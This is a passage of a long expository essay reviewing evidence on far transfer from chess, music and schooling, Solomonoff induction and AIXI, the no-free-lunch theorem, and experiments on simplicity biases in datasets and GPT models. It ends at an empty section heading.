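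Chess players have better general abilities than other people. According to *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017), the gap is about half a standard deviation, equivalent to seven or eight points on an IQ test. But chess may not have caused the gap, because people who are good at solving problems may be more likely to take up chess and keep playing. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to teach chess to some people and not to others.

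Sala and Gobet combined the results of many such experiments on children, along with experiments on music lessons and on exercises meant to improve working memory. The table shows how far the trained children outperformed the others on tests of general abilities and school subjects, in standard deviations:

| Training | All studies | Passive control group | Active control group |
|---|---|---|---|
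| Chess | 0.34 | not given | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

A passive control group carries on as usual, while an active one takes up a different new activity. The difference matters because any new activity can affect test scores. Suppose children on any exciting new course score three points higher because they are more motivated or their teachers expect more of them. Children who learn chess will then beat classmates who had ordinary lessons by three points, even if they have learned nothing except chess. If the classmates took an equally exciting course in something else, both groups would gain the three points, and the effect would cancel out.

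The control group's activity has to be demanding enough for people to believe it could help them. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, describe a laboratory in Padua that repeatedly reported large benefits from a memory exercise for older adults. Its control groups often only filled in questionnaires about their lives. When other researchers compared the same exercise with a challenging visual search task, they found a small improvement on similar memory tasks and no far transfer.

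An active control group could also hide a real benefit. If chess and draughts both improved children's reasoning, comparing them would show no difference. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?*, avoided this problem by using both kinds of control group. In their larger experiment, 233 Italian children took 25 hours of chess, 25 hours of draughts, or only their ordinary lessons, and then tried six mathematics problems. After adjustment for age and earlier scores, the chess group averaged 1.64 correct answers, the draughts group 1.75 and the others 1.83. These differences could easily be due to chance, but neither game group outscored the children who had only ordinary lessons. However, the test may have been too short and too hard to detect a small gain, as most children solved only one or two problems.

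In a second experiment, 15 hours of chess or Go replaced some of the children's mathematics and science lessons. The chess class averaged 2.30 correct answers, the Go class 1.63 and the class with normal lessons 2.60. Each group was a single class, so some of these differences may have come from the classes rather than the games.

Sala and Gobet also describe a much larger English trial, in which researchers randomly assigned classes containing nearly 4,000 pupils to a year with or without chess lessons. One year after the lessons ended, the two groups did equally well in national tests of mathematics, science and literacy. The trial had no active control group, but this hardly matters because it found no benefit that such a group could help explain. The trial could have missed a benefit that faded within the year.

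Gobet and Sala later combined the evidence on chess, music, working-memory exercises, video games and games involving physical exercise, from studies with nearly 22,000 participants. Average far transfer was 0.12 standard deviations across all experiments, but fell to 0.00 when they used only active control groups and corrected for unpublished results. The averages for the separate kinds of training ranged from −0.03 to 0.02, and chance could explain the differences between them. The figure for chess, 0.01, came from only three groups of children. Near transfer did occur in the earlier analysis, where working-memory exercises improved children's scores on other memory tasks by about 0.44 standard deviations, even compared with active control groups.

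Not everyone accepts these conclusions. An analysis by Au and colleagues found no meaningful difference between studies with active and passive control groups. Gobet and Sala object that this analysis mixed near transfer, where the choice of control group makes little difference, with far transfer. They acknowledge that video-game training shows no sign of a placebo effect.

*We Can Boost IQ* (2020) reanalyses a school training experiment by the psychologist Kvashchev and argues that it produced far transfer, which was strongest at a later retest. Several of the 28 tests showed clear gains when the analysts compared individual pupils, but not when they compared whole classes. The paper objects that there were too few classes to detect real effects. But pupils in one class share a teacher, so treating them as independent cases makes the evidence look stronger than it is. One disputed experiment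 isn't enough to overturn the larger body of results, though it is a reason to repeat it with more classes.

### A specific skill and the ability to acquire it

Gobet and Sala think the lack of far transfer refutes theories of "learning to learn", at least as explanations of far transfer. These theories hold that training at one task improves a general mechanism that people then use for others. The experiments are good evidence that short courses don't improve such a mechanism much, but poor evidence about whether people have one, because people could use the same mechanism for many tasks even if practice at one didn't improve it.

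Chunking may be a general learning mechanism. Chess players, musicians and programmers all seem to build large stores of familiar patterns through practice. The patterns differ by field, but people may acquire them in much the same way. The memory experiments fit this idea but don't prove it, because different mechanisms could produce similar patterns of recall.

Most training experiments measure how well people perform a second task, not how quickly they learn it. Thorndike and Woodworth recognised that practising one task might not change how well people perform another, but might still help them learn it faster. The English trial is some evidence against this for chess, since pupils who had become faster learners should have pulled ahead during the following year.

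These courses are also very short. Gobet and Simon cite an estimate that expertise takes about 10,000 hours of practice, and 25 hours of lessons can't show the effects of that much chess. But there is little reason to expect longer practice to produce more far transfer. Sala and Gobet point out that experts' knowledge becomes more specialised as they improve, and that doctors' expertise transfers only partly even between cardiology and neurology.

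### Reading, mathematics and a year of school

Some learned skills do carry over to other tasks. Someone who can read can learn about chess, bridges or Spanish from a book, and arithmetic is useful in a shop as well as a laboratory. Thorndike and Woodworth's theory allows for this, because reading is an element of learning any subject from a book. Such skills are internal mechanisms that different tasks share, and schools teach many of them for far longer than any chess course lasts.

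People with more education score higher on intelligence tests, but people with high scores also tend to stay in education longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) therefore combines studies that try to separate cause from effect. Norway, for example, added two years of compulsory schooling at different times in different places during the 1960s, so researchers could compare young men who had to stay on with others who could still leave. They estimated a gain of 3.7 IQ points per extra year of schooling.

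Across studies of more than 600,000 people, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found gains of roughly one to five points per year of education, on every broad type of ability they examined. The estimates depend on the kind of study:

| Comparison | Gain per year of education | Average age when tested |
|---|---|---|
| Children born just before or after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.23 points | 10 |
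| People affected or unaffected by a change in compulsory schooling | 2.06 points | 48 |
| People with more or less education, allowing for earlier test scores | 1.20 points | 63 |

The largest figure is the hardest to interpret because nearly half of the results behind it came from tests of skills that schools teach directly, such as reading and arithmetic. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (2024) argues that the smallest figure may be too high because of errors in the early tests. Two teenagers with the same score on an early test may differ in ability, and the more able one is more likely to go to university. Later tests can then make it look as if university caused a difference that was already there. The studies of compulsory schooling largely avoid both problems, so they are the best evidence that school has a broad and lasting effect.

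When schooling raises scores on many tests, it may have improved one underlying ability or many separate skills. In *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) tried to distinguish these possibilities using data from 1,091 Scots, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at age 11. At about 70 they took ten tests, from which the researchers calculated a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across tests. If education had raised the general factor, scores should have risen most on the tests most closely related to it. A model in which education affected seven of the tests separately, and the general factor not at all, fitted the data better. Education had no clear effect on the other three tests, which all required people to hold a sequence in mind.

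But all the models fitted well, so this is only moderate evidence for separate skills. Ritchie and colleagues add that a general benefit might have faded by age 70, and that learning to read or do basic mathematics before age 11 might have had general effects that their study couldn't detect.

Schooling seems to have a broader effect. In *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022) studied 6,567 children aged nine to eleven and found that more schooling improved working memory and the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, as well as knowledge. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* (2020) suggests several possible explanations. Children may learn useful strategies or become better at taking tests, or years of demanding work may improve memory and reasoning themselves. A child who has learned to repeat a list under her breath will do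 better on many memory tests, even if her underlying memory hasn't changed.

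## Solomonoff's universal predictor

Training experiments can't settle whether a few principles are enough for learning, because every participant already has a memory, motives and years of experience. A mathematician can study what the principles achieve without these. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff did this by combining Occam's razor and Bayesian updating into a method of prediction called Solomonoff induction.

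The method predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. It can be applied to many kinds of data, since a computer can store weather records, photographs and chess games as 0s and 1s. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* argues that researchers can restate other kinds of learning, such as sorting objects into categories, as predicting how a sequence continues.

### Simplicity as the length of a program

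Solomonoff's method measures the simplicity of an object *x* by its Kolmogorov complexity K(*x*), the length of its shortest program in bits:

K(*x*) = the smallest length(*p*) for which U(*p*) = *x*

Here U is a fixed general-purpose computer, called the *reference machine*, and U(*p*) is its output when it runs the program *p*. A number made of a thousand 9s is simple because a one-line program can print it. A thousand digits picked at random are almost certainly complex because they have no pattern, so any program that prints them has to contain nearly all of them.

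A source of data also has a complexity, even if it involves chance. This is the length of the shortest program that calculates the probability of each next digit. A fair coin is a very simple source because the program only has to output "one half" every time, although most of the sequences a coin produces are very complex.

### Building the predictor

The predictor works in four steps:

1. Consider every program that the reference machine can run.
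2. Give each program a weight of 2^(−length), so that every extra bit halves the weight.
3. Discard the programs whose output contradicts the data so far.
4. Add up the weight of the remaining programs that print 1 next. Their share of the total remaining weight is the probability that the next digit is 1.

The weights are a prior that favours simple hypotheses, and the last two steps are Bayesian updating. Each program must mark its own ending, so that no program is the beginning of another. This keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1.

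Here is a toy version with only three programs, whose lengths are invented. The data are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1.

| Program | Length | Share of weight before the data | Share after the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 0 forever | 8 bits | 79% | 0% |
| Alternate 0 and 1 forever | 10 bits | 20% | 94% |
| Print 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, then 1 forever | 14 bits | 1% | 6% |

The first program starts with the most weight, but the first 1 rules it out. The remaining two both fit all six digits, and the alternating program has 16 times the weight of the other because it is four bits shorter. The predictor therefore gives the next digit a 94% chance of being 0. The full version has infinitely many programs, including some that alternate a million times and then stop, so the probability it gives never reaches 100%.

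Each weight can also be interpreted as the chance of writing that program by tossing a coin for each bit, which is 2^(−10) for a particular 10-bit program. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* presents this as a fundamental justification for Occam's razor, because a preference for short programs follows from treating all strings of coin tosses alike. But equal treatment alone doesn't lead to the razor. Someone has to choose to apply it to programs, since a learner that treats all data sequences alike never learns anything, as Yudkowsky's example showed.

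Each program prints a fixed sequence, but the method also works for sources that involve chance. Adding up the programs is equivalent, apart from a constant factor, to averaging the predictions of every source a computer could simulate, each weighted by 2^(−K).

### How much error the predictor can make

Suppose that a source μ produces the digits, and that a program can calculate its probabilities. At each step, the predictor's error is the difference between its probability for a 1 and the true probability. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if we square these errors and add them up, the expected total has a limit:

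total expected squared error < (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ)

Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* states the limit in this form for sequences of 0s and 1s, and the derivation adds a constant that doesn't depend on the source or the length of the sequence. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) gives a figure twice as large because it also counts the error in the probability of a 0.

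Since ln 2 is about 0.693, the total expected squared error for a source of 1,000 bits is at most about 347, however long the sequence continues. If the true chance of rain is 0.7 and the predictor's estimate is 0.6, the squared error is 0.01. The expected number of errors of that size is therefore at most about 34,700. Over a million predictions, the typical error would be less than two percentage points.

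The reason is easiest to see for a source that involves no chance, such as a 1,000-bit program that prints a fixed sequence. If the learner always guesses the digit predicted by the programs with more total weight, each mistake rules out programs that hold at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 2^(−1,000), the weight of the correct program, so the learner can make at most 1,000 mistakes.

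For a random source μ, the proof uses the fact that the predictor assigns every sequence at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ assigns it, up to a constant factor. A common score for predictions is *log loss*, which is 1 bit when an event given probability 1/2 happens, 2 bits when the probability was 1/4, and so on. The predictor's total log loss exceeds that of someone who knows the true probabilities by at most about K(μ) bits. A standard inequality then turns this bound into the limit on squared errors.

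The same reasoning limits the advantage of specialists. A program designed for one source can beat Solomonoff's predictor on that source, because it doesn't have to learn which source it is predicting. But *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that the specialist's lead in total log loss can never exceed the specialist's length in bits on the reference machine. A 1,000-bit weather program would lead by at most 1,000 bits, however long the two predictors ran.

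All this assumes that a program can simulate the source or at least predict it well. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* considers this a very weak assumption, since the known laws of physics seem to satisfy it. Tom Sterkenburg's chapter *Solomonoff induction* replies that it is still an inductive assumption, and quotes a statistician's joke that nature doesn't share statisticians' computational limits. The assumption favours sequences with patterns, which is how the predictor can succeed despite the no-free-lunch theorem.

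### Learning one task and learning two

The predictor uses the same learning method for weather, chess and Spanish without any adjustment, and the same proof covers all three. This is the best evidence that two principles can be enough for broad ability, at least for a learner with unlimited computing power.

But the limit on error grows with the complexity of the source, from about 3.5 for a source of 10 bits to 347 for one of 1,000 bits and 347,000 for one of a million bits. The learner has to get this information from the data, and as Chernov and colleagues point out, each 0 or 1 can supply only one bit. The learner will use the same method on two tasks that have nothing in common, but it will end up with a separate solution for each.

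Tasks that do have something in common are cheaper to learn together. *Conditional complexity*, written K(*x*|*y*), is the length of the shortest program that produces *x* when it already has *y*. For Ana, who knows Spanish, the conditional complexity of Italian is lower than its full complexity. The complexity of two things together is never much more than

K(*y*) + K(*x*|*y*)

Suppose two tasks have a complexity of 1,000 bits each and share 700 of those bits. A learner that starts from nothing on each task has to learn 2,000 bits. One that learns both together needs 1,000 bits for the first and 300 more for the second, or 1,300 in total. The limit on total squared error falls from about 693 to 451, ignoring small additions such as the information about when one task ends and the other begins. With ten such tasks, all sharing the same 700 bits, the totals would be 10,000 bits separately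 and 3,700 together.

Chernov and colleagues give the extreme example of a sequence that repeats one colour picture forever. A picture of 512 by 512 dots can contain over six million bits of information, so the original limit would allow millions of errors. But anyone who has seen the picture once can guess what comes next. Chernov and colleagues prove that after a learner has seen some data, its future errors are limited by the complexity of the source given those data, plus a small term that depends on the amount of data. This limit is much lower once the picture has appeared, because little remains to be learned.

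Solomonoff's predictor automatically uses structure shared between tasks if it treats all its experience as one long sequence. *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) calls this use of earlier knowledge "a kind of grand transfer learning scheme". Earlier knowledge also does little harm, because ignoring it adds almost nothing to a program's length. The negative transfer that Goldfeder and colleagues describe in AI models comes partly from limited capacity, and the ideal predictor has no such limit. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) uses the same reasoning to conclude that having an existing trained model never makes a task more complex.

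However, the 700 shared bits in the example are an assumption. We can use the mathematics to calculate how much a learner gains from shared structure, but not how much structure chess, bridge design and novel-writing share.

### The choice of reference machine

How long a program must be to do a task depends on the machine that runs it. Sorting a list takes one command in some programming languages and twenty lines in others, so what is simple on one reference machine may be complex on another.

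For prediction, the difference between machines is bounded, because any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by using a translation program. If the translator is 500 bits long, a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe on one machine takes at most 1,500 on the other, and the limit on total error rises from 347 to 520. That increase hardly matters over a million predictions, but it can matter a great deal at the start, and *Universal Learning Theory* accepts that predictions can be arbitrary for sequences shorter than a typical translator.

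*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* concedes that any sequence, however complicated, would have complexity 1 on some suitably designed machine. An engineer could also build the rules and best openings of chess into a machine so that chess counts as simple. The choice of computer would then have put task-specific structure into the prior.

The treatise offers two replies. One is to use only "natural" machines without such peculiarities, but nobody has managed to define these. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes Markus Müller's attempt to identify natural machines by how easily each one imitates the others, which ended in a proof that this approach has no solution. The other reply is to give the predictor everything people already know, perhaps all of science, before it starts. The choice of machine would then make little difference,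 but the learner would rely on a vast store of knowledge as well as two principles.

The problem is worse for a learner that has to act. Hutter extended Solomonoff's method to action with AIXI, an idealised reinforcement-learning agent. AIXI weights every computable environment by its simplicity, updates these weights on what it observes, and chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward. Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence scores an agent by its average reward across all computable environments, also weighted by simplicity, so AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses the same reference machine as AIXI.

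Acting is harder than predicting, partly because a reward can contain much less information than an observation. Chernov and colleagues point out that the number of errors may then grow like 2^K instead of K. A learner who can read a 20-bit code on a label needs 20 bits of data, but one who only finds out whether each guess opens the lock may need about a million guesses.

Leike and Hutter prove that a bad choice of reference machine can mislead AIXI permanently. On one such machine, AIXI starts out almost certain that departing from a particular routine will bring zero reward forever. It keeps to the routine as long as it expects some reward from doing so, and so never learns that this belief is false. In a game that rewards guessing the next digit correctly, AIXI could keep following a routine that is right only a third of the time, even though tossing a coin would be right half the time.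 Leike and Hutter also show that the intelligence score depends on the machine, and that on some machines an agent that does nothing scores almost as well as any agent could.

The machines in these proofs are highly artificial, but the proofs show that an agent has to explore, which a predictor doesn't. A predictor sees the next digit whatever it guesses, while an agent sees only the results of its own actions, so it needs a reason to try ones that look unpromising. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions one remedy, Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. But exploring can be dangerous. According to Leike and Hutter, one agent that explores enough to overcome any bad prior has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

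### What a real computer can do

No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, because it would have to go through infinitely many programs and determine what each will print next. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general procedure can distinguish these from programs that are merely slow.

*Solomonoff induction* explains a broader obstacle, found by the philosopher Hilary Putnam: every predictor that a computer can run fails on some computable patterns. For any such predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing the digit to which the predictor gives the lower probability. A program can print this sequence by running the predictor, so the sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it.

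Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, turned this argument into a theorem about complexity. For any computable predictor, a program only slightly longer than the predictor can generate a sequence it fails to learn, so a 200-bit predictor must fail on some sequence with a complexity of about 200 bits. A computable predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to 1,000 bits must therefore have a complexity of about 1,000 bits or more. Legg concludes that very powerful predictors can't be elegant, even with unlimited time and data.

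Legg's other results weaken the theorem's apparent case against the idea that a few principles are enough. A simple predictor can learn many complex sequences, such as any that repeat a single string, however long the string is. The extra complexity also doesn't have to be a collection of separate solutions. Legg describes a predictor of about 1,000 bits that can learn every sequence with complexity up to 1,000 bits. It stores a single number, the count of programs up to 1,000 bits long that keep printing forever, and uses it for every sequence.

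Legg also proves that the sequences that require a complex predictor are extremely slow to compute. One short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program reaches the *n*th digit in fewer than 2^*n* steps. For the hundredth digit, the limit is more than 10^30 steps, so the predictor can probably learn almost any sequence that a scientist would record. A simple predictor can therefore be very general, but it may also be very slow. This one runs every program up to a certain length, and it could need more than 10^60 steps to predict the next digit after the first hundred.

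Defenders of Solomonoff induction regard it as a standard for practical methods to approach. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* compares it with perfect chess, which a computer could play by examining every possible continuation to the end of the game. No computer will ever do this, but good chess programs examine some of the continuations and estimate the rest. Similarly, one approximation of Solomonoff's method adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so a program that takes twice as long counts as one bit longer.

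The essay *Against strong bayesianism* objects that an ideal version of a process can be a different kind of thing from the process. A giant table listing the best response to every situation would behave perfectly without thinking, and studying it would teach us little about thought. The essay argues that Solomonoff's predictor is similar, because it simulates every possible universe. One commenter replied that engineers learn from the Carnot engine, a perfectly efficient heat engine that nobody can build. The comparison is fair, but although the Carnot engine sets a limit on efficiency, it leaves out most of what a working engine needs.

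A theorem in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) covers predictors whose average log loss is slightly worse than the ideal. Their extra error stays small when averaged over all sources, with simpler sources counting more. On a particular source, however, the worst-case error can grow in proportion to 2^K, where K is the source's complexity in bits. An average shortfall of a thousandth of a bit could add an error of roughly 1 when K is 10 and about a million when K is 30. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why AI systems can do well on typical tasks and badly on rare ones. The same limit applies to the neural networks that *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) trained to approximate Solomonoff's method.

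Time is the more serious limitation. A learner that tries programs in order of length may have to go through about 2^K of them before it finds one of K bits. *Zeta Distribution and Transfer Learning Problem* (2018) shows that the total search time is no more than 2^(K+1) times the running time of the solution. For a solution of only 40 bits, this limit is about two trillion times the running time. If the learner already knows 28 of the 40 bits from earlier tasks, the limit falls to about 8,000 times. Knowing 70% of the solution reduces the data needed by 70% and can make the search about 270 million times faster.

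A learner with limited time may also need shortcuts that suit a particular problem. For example, a Rubik's cube takes at most 20 moves to solve from any position, as the treatise mentions, but nobody can find those moves by thinking through all the possibilities. People who solve the cube quickly have memorised sequences of moves that are useful for almost nothing else. A general method can still produce such shortcuts, as it may produce chess masters' chunks, but the learner also has to find them in a reasonable time.

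*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) shows that efficient prediction would be possible if a computer could feasibly estimate time-limited Kolmogorov complexity. Without such a method, a learner has to rely on earlier tasks to narrow the search, and a preference for simplicity doesn't guarantee that they will help. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) considers a world where each task's solution is drawn at random from Solomonoff's prior. Most solutions there are simple, but past data almost never contain enough information about a new solution to speed up the search much. Experience makes a learner faster only if its tasks have more in common than simplicity.

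## The no-free-lunch theorem and real datasets

Solomonoff's predictor works because its prior favours sequences with patterns, and a sceptic can ask what justifies that prior. Wolpert (1996) proved in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that if every possible problem is equally probable, all learners do equally well on average. People often take this result, the no-free-lunch theorem, to mean that each kind of problem needs its own learner.

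### Wolpert's theorem

The theorem is about supervised learning, in which a learner sees some items with their correct labels and then has to label others. Its score counts only the items it hasn't seen, since it could memorise the rest, and treats all wrong answers equally. The crucial assumption is that every possible way of labelling the items is equally probable. All learners then have the same expected error on the unseen items, which is 1/2 for yes/no labels and (C − 1)/C for C possible labels.

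A small case shows why. Mia has seen 97 of the 100 films in a collection and liked them all, and a learner has to guess whether she will like the other three. If all 2^100 possible lists of her opinions are equally probable, each of the eight ways to complete her list has a probability of 1/8, whatever she thought of the first 97. The table shows how many correct guesses two learners would make:

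| Mia's real opinions | Learner guesses yes, yes, yes | Learner guesses yes, no, no |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 3 | 1 |
| yes, yes, no | 2 | 2 |
| yes, no, yes | 2 | 2 |
| yes, no, no | 1 | 3 |
| no, yes, yes | 2 | 0 |
| no, yes, no | 1 | 1 |
| no, no, yes | 1 | 1 |
| no, no, no | 0 | 2 |
| **Average** | **1.5** | **1.5** |

Any other learner would also average 1.5 correct guesses. Whatever it guesses about a film, the guess is correct for exactly four of the eight lists. Over three films, that makes 12 correct guesses across the eight lists, or an average of 1.5 per list.

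Feedback doesn't help either. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of someone who guesses each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty and then finds out. Over three days, there are eight possible sequences of tasty and not-tasty oatmeal. Every method of guessing is right on all three days in one sequence, wrong on one day in three sequences, wrong on two days in another three, and wrong on all three days in the remaining one.

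The theorem applies equally to methods that seem absurd. Researchers often choose between learners by cross-validation: they hold back some of the data and pick the learner that predicts them best. Wolpert invented "anti-cross-validation", which picks the learner that predicts them worst. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, admits that it is hard to construct problems on which anti-cross-validation wins. But if we weight each problem by the size of the win, there must be as many of these as there are problems on which cross-validation wins.

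### Two related theorems

Another no-free-lunch theorem makes no assumption about which problems are probable. According to this theorem, every learner does badly on some task that another learner does well on. In a textbook version that Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss, the learner sees at most half of the possible items, and on some task its expected error is over 1/4 while another learner makes no errors.

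This is much weaker than Wolpert's theorem. It would hold even if a learner failed on only one task in a trillion, and it allows some learners to be better than others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe results about prediction in which, for every learner, there is another that succeeds on all the same tasks and on others too, so no learner is the best.

In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready proved a theorem about searching for the best of many options by testing them. Suppose an engineer wants the strongest bridge and tests one design after another in a simulator. All search methods that never repeat a test do equally well when we average over every possible way of assigning strengths to designs. A method that moves towards stronger designs therefore does no better on average than one that moves towards weaker ones.

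Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that, when all the problems in a set are equally probable, search methods perform equally well on average if and only if shuffling the strengths among the designs always produces another problem in the set. The website *No Free Lunch Theorems* quotes Igel and Toussaint's summary of this result. Igel and Toussaint argue that practical sets of problems are unlikely to meet this condition. In real bridges, making a beam slightly thicker usually changes the strength only slightly, and shuffling would destroy this regularity.

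### Whether each problem needs its own learner

The argument for specialised learners is that if any learner that succeeds on some problems must fail on others, engineers should build a different learner for each kind of problem. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorem in their case against general intelligence.

But under Wolpert's assumption, a specialised learner does no better than any other. A learner designed only to predict Mia's taste in films would also average 1.5. Specialised design helps only if the designer knows something that the assumption rules out, such as that people who like 97 films tend to like the next one. If the world contains such regularities, a general learner may be able to find them too.

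Under the assumption of equal probability, a typical problem has no pattern. Of all possible lists of 100 yes/no answers, fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by 11 bits or more. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore regard the assumption as equivalent to saying that learning is impossible. The learner in Yudkowsky's example, which learns nothing from four thousand heads, has the same prior.

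Wolpert claimed that nobody can formally justify preferring one learner to another without assuming something about the world. He explicitly denied in the 1996 paper that all learners are equally good in practice. He added that knowing real problems aren't uniformly random doesn't by itself tell us which learner to use. A learner does well to the extent that it is "aligned" with the problems it is applied to. This seems right, but it leaves open whether real problems have enough in common for one learner to be aligned with most of them.

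Sterkenburg and Grünwald propose a compromise. Many standard learning methods take two inputs, the data and a "model", a set of hypotheses that the user chooses. A statistician might use the same fitting procedure with straight lines for one task and curves for another. Machine learning theory can show that the procedure makes good use of whichever set it is given, without showing that the set was a good choice. Tasks then share a learning method, but each also needs its own assumptions. Supporters of a simplicity prior hope instead to use one set of assumptions for every task.

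### Replacing the uniform prior

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) keeps most of Wolpert's set-up but uses Solomonoff's prior, which makes simple labellings more probable.

We can see the effect by changing the probabilities for Mia's last three films. Suppose that, after 97 favourable opinions, the probability that she will like all three is 1/2, and the other seven possible outcomes are equally likely. A learner that guesses "yes" three times now averages 2.14 correct answers, while one that guesses "no" three times averages 0.86.

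Lattimore and Hutter prove that some learner beats chance under their prior, as long as there are enough items and only a fixed number are unseen. As the number of items grows, the labelling "yes to everything" keeps a certain share of the prior, while the share of a labelling that switches to no only in the last few items shrinks towards zero. A learner that predicts yes after an unbroken run of yeses therefore does slightly better than chance. They call this result "extremely weak", since the gain may be tiny.

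Their stronger result is about a learner that always picks the simplest labelling that fits its training data. If these are a small random sample from a large and easily described collection, its error rate is at most about

2 × (complexity of the true labelling in bits) ÷ (number of training examples)

plus some smaller terms. For a rule of 1,000 bits and 100,000 examples, this comes to about 2%.

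The sample has to be well spread. Suppose each of the sixteen four-digit strings of 0s and 1s, from 0000 to 1111, is labeled with its first digit. A learner that sees only the first eight strings sees only the label 0. The simplest rule that fits these labels is that every label is 0, which is wrong for the other eight strings. If a coin toss decides which strings the learner sees, it will probably find the right rule.

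No computer can run this learner, because it has to calculate Kolmogorov complexity. Wolpert replies that Lattimore and Hutter have assumed a particular prior, which is consistent with the theorem. They would agree that it is an assumption, but they consider it a universal one because it favours no particular kind of structure. Both sides accept the mathematics, and the remaining question is whether real problems are simple enough for such a prior to suit them.

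### How simple real data are

To look for structure in real datasets, Goldblum and colleagues compressed a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, including the program needed to decompress it. After they shuffled the data, the same method compressed it only to 837 megabytes, so much of the saving came from the order of the data. The difference was proportionally smaller for recorded speech, which compressed to 8.4 gigabytes in its original order and 9.7 after shuffling.

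Labels matter more for Wolpert's theorem, and Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress them. Suppose there are 50,000 pictures in ten equally common classes. A plain list of the labels takes about 166,000 bits. If a network gives each correct label a probability of 80%, someone who has the pictures and the network needs about 16,000 bits to recover the list. The program for building the network and decoding the labels takes about 20,000 more. The labels are therefore compressible if the network can be described in fewer than 130,000 bits.

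To keep the description short, the researchers trained networks in which between 250 and 5,000 adjustable numbers determined all the parameters. They achieved large reductions in length on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs, and on most of the data tables they tried. This rules out the idea, which hardly anyone held, that the labels are uniformly random.

The result is weaker evidence that different datasets have the same structure. Two datasets can both be compressible for unrelated reasons, just as Spanish grammar and the rules of chess both have short descriptions but little in common. Published datasets are also a selected sample, because researchers seldom publish data from which nothing can be learned. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure their observations hold for all datasets.

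### Image networks that learned from tables

A better test of a shared bias is to use a learner on data it wasn't designed for. Goldblum and colleagues did this with convolutional networks, which are built for images. Their design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Neither assumption makes sense for a table of airline flights, for example, where the columns could be in any order.

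The researchers turned each row of a table into a small picture, with one pixel for each feature, and trained networks to predict the labels. The tasks included predicting flight delays and whether people would click on something. The networks performed well on new rows even though the data weren't originally images.

Goldblum and colleagues explain this with a theorem that connects simplicity to performance on new data. With probability 1 − δ,

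error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2*n*)

where K is the length of the compressed network in bits and *n* is the number of training examples. If a network compresses to 10,000 bits and learns from a million examples, its error rate on new data is almost certainly no more than six percentage points higher than on the training data. For the tables, the limit was close to the error that the researchers actually measured. They conclude that simplicity explains almost all of the networks' success.

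That conclusion is a little too strong. The researchers restricted the networks to make them compress well, so the experiment mainly shows that these tasks have simple solutions that an image network can represent. It doesn't show that an unrestricted network would have found them. They also trained a separate network for each table, so the result is evidence for a shared learning method but not for a shared model.

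### Number sequences and untrained networks

Goldblum and colleagues also studied GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. They generated number sequences from short formulas that used addition, multiplication, whole-number division, the number 2 and the position in the sequence. For example, (2 + *i*) × *i* gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produces it. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as its complexity rose, much as in Solomonoff's prior. This bias towards simple sequences was stronger in the largest version of GPT-3 than in the smallest.

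GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, so the researchers tested GPT-2, an earlier model, before any training, when its parameters were still random. They had it produce a million sequences of ten symbols, each either 0 or 1, and counted how often each sequence appeared. Sequences that repeated a short unit, such as 0, 1, 0, 1, were far more common than patternless ones.

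In longer sequences, however, the preference of the untrained models was tiny. The table gives the average complexity of 100,000 sequences of 100 symbols from each source:

| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random choice | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2 (three sizes) | 97.99–98.00 |
| Trained GPT-2, base size | 60.81 |
| Trained GPT-2, medium | 48.41 |
| Trained GPT-2, large | 46.34 |

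The untrained models differed from random choice by less than 0.4%, although the difference is statistically clear with so many sequences. Nearly all of the preference for simplicity in these long sequences therefore came from training. This matters for the question of general learning because a preference learned from text is part of the model's knowledge, and a model trained on different data might not have it.

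### What happens when the bias is weaker

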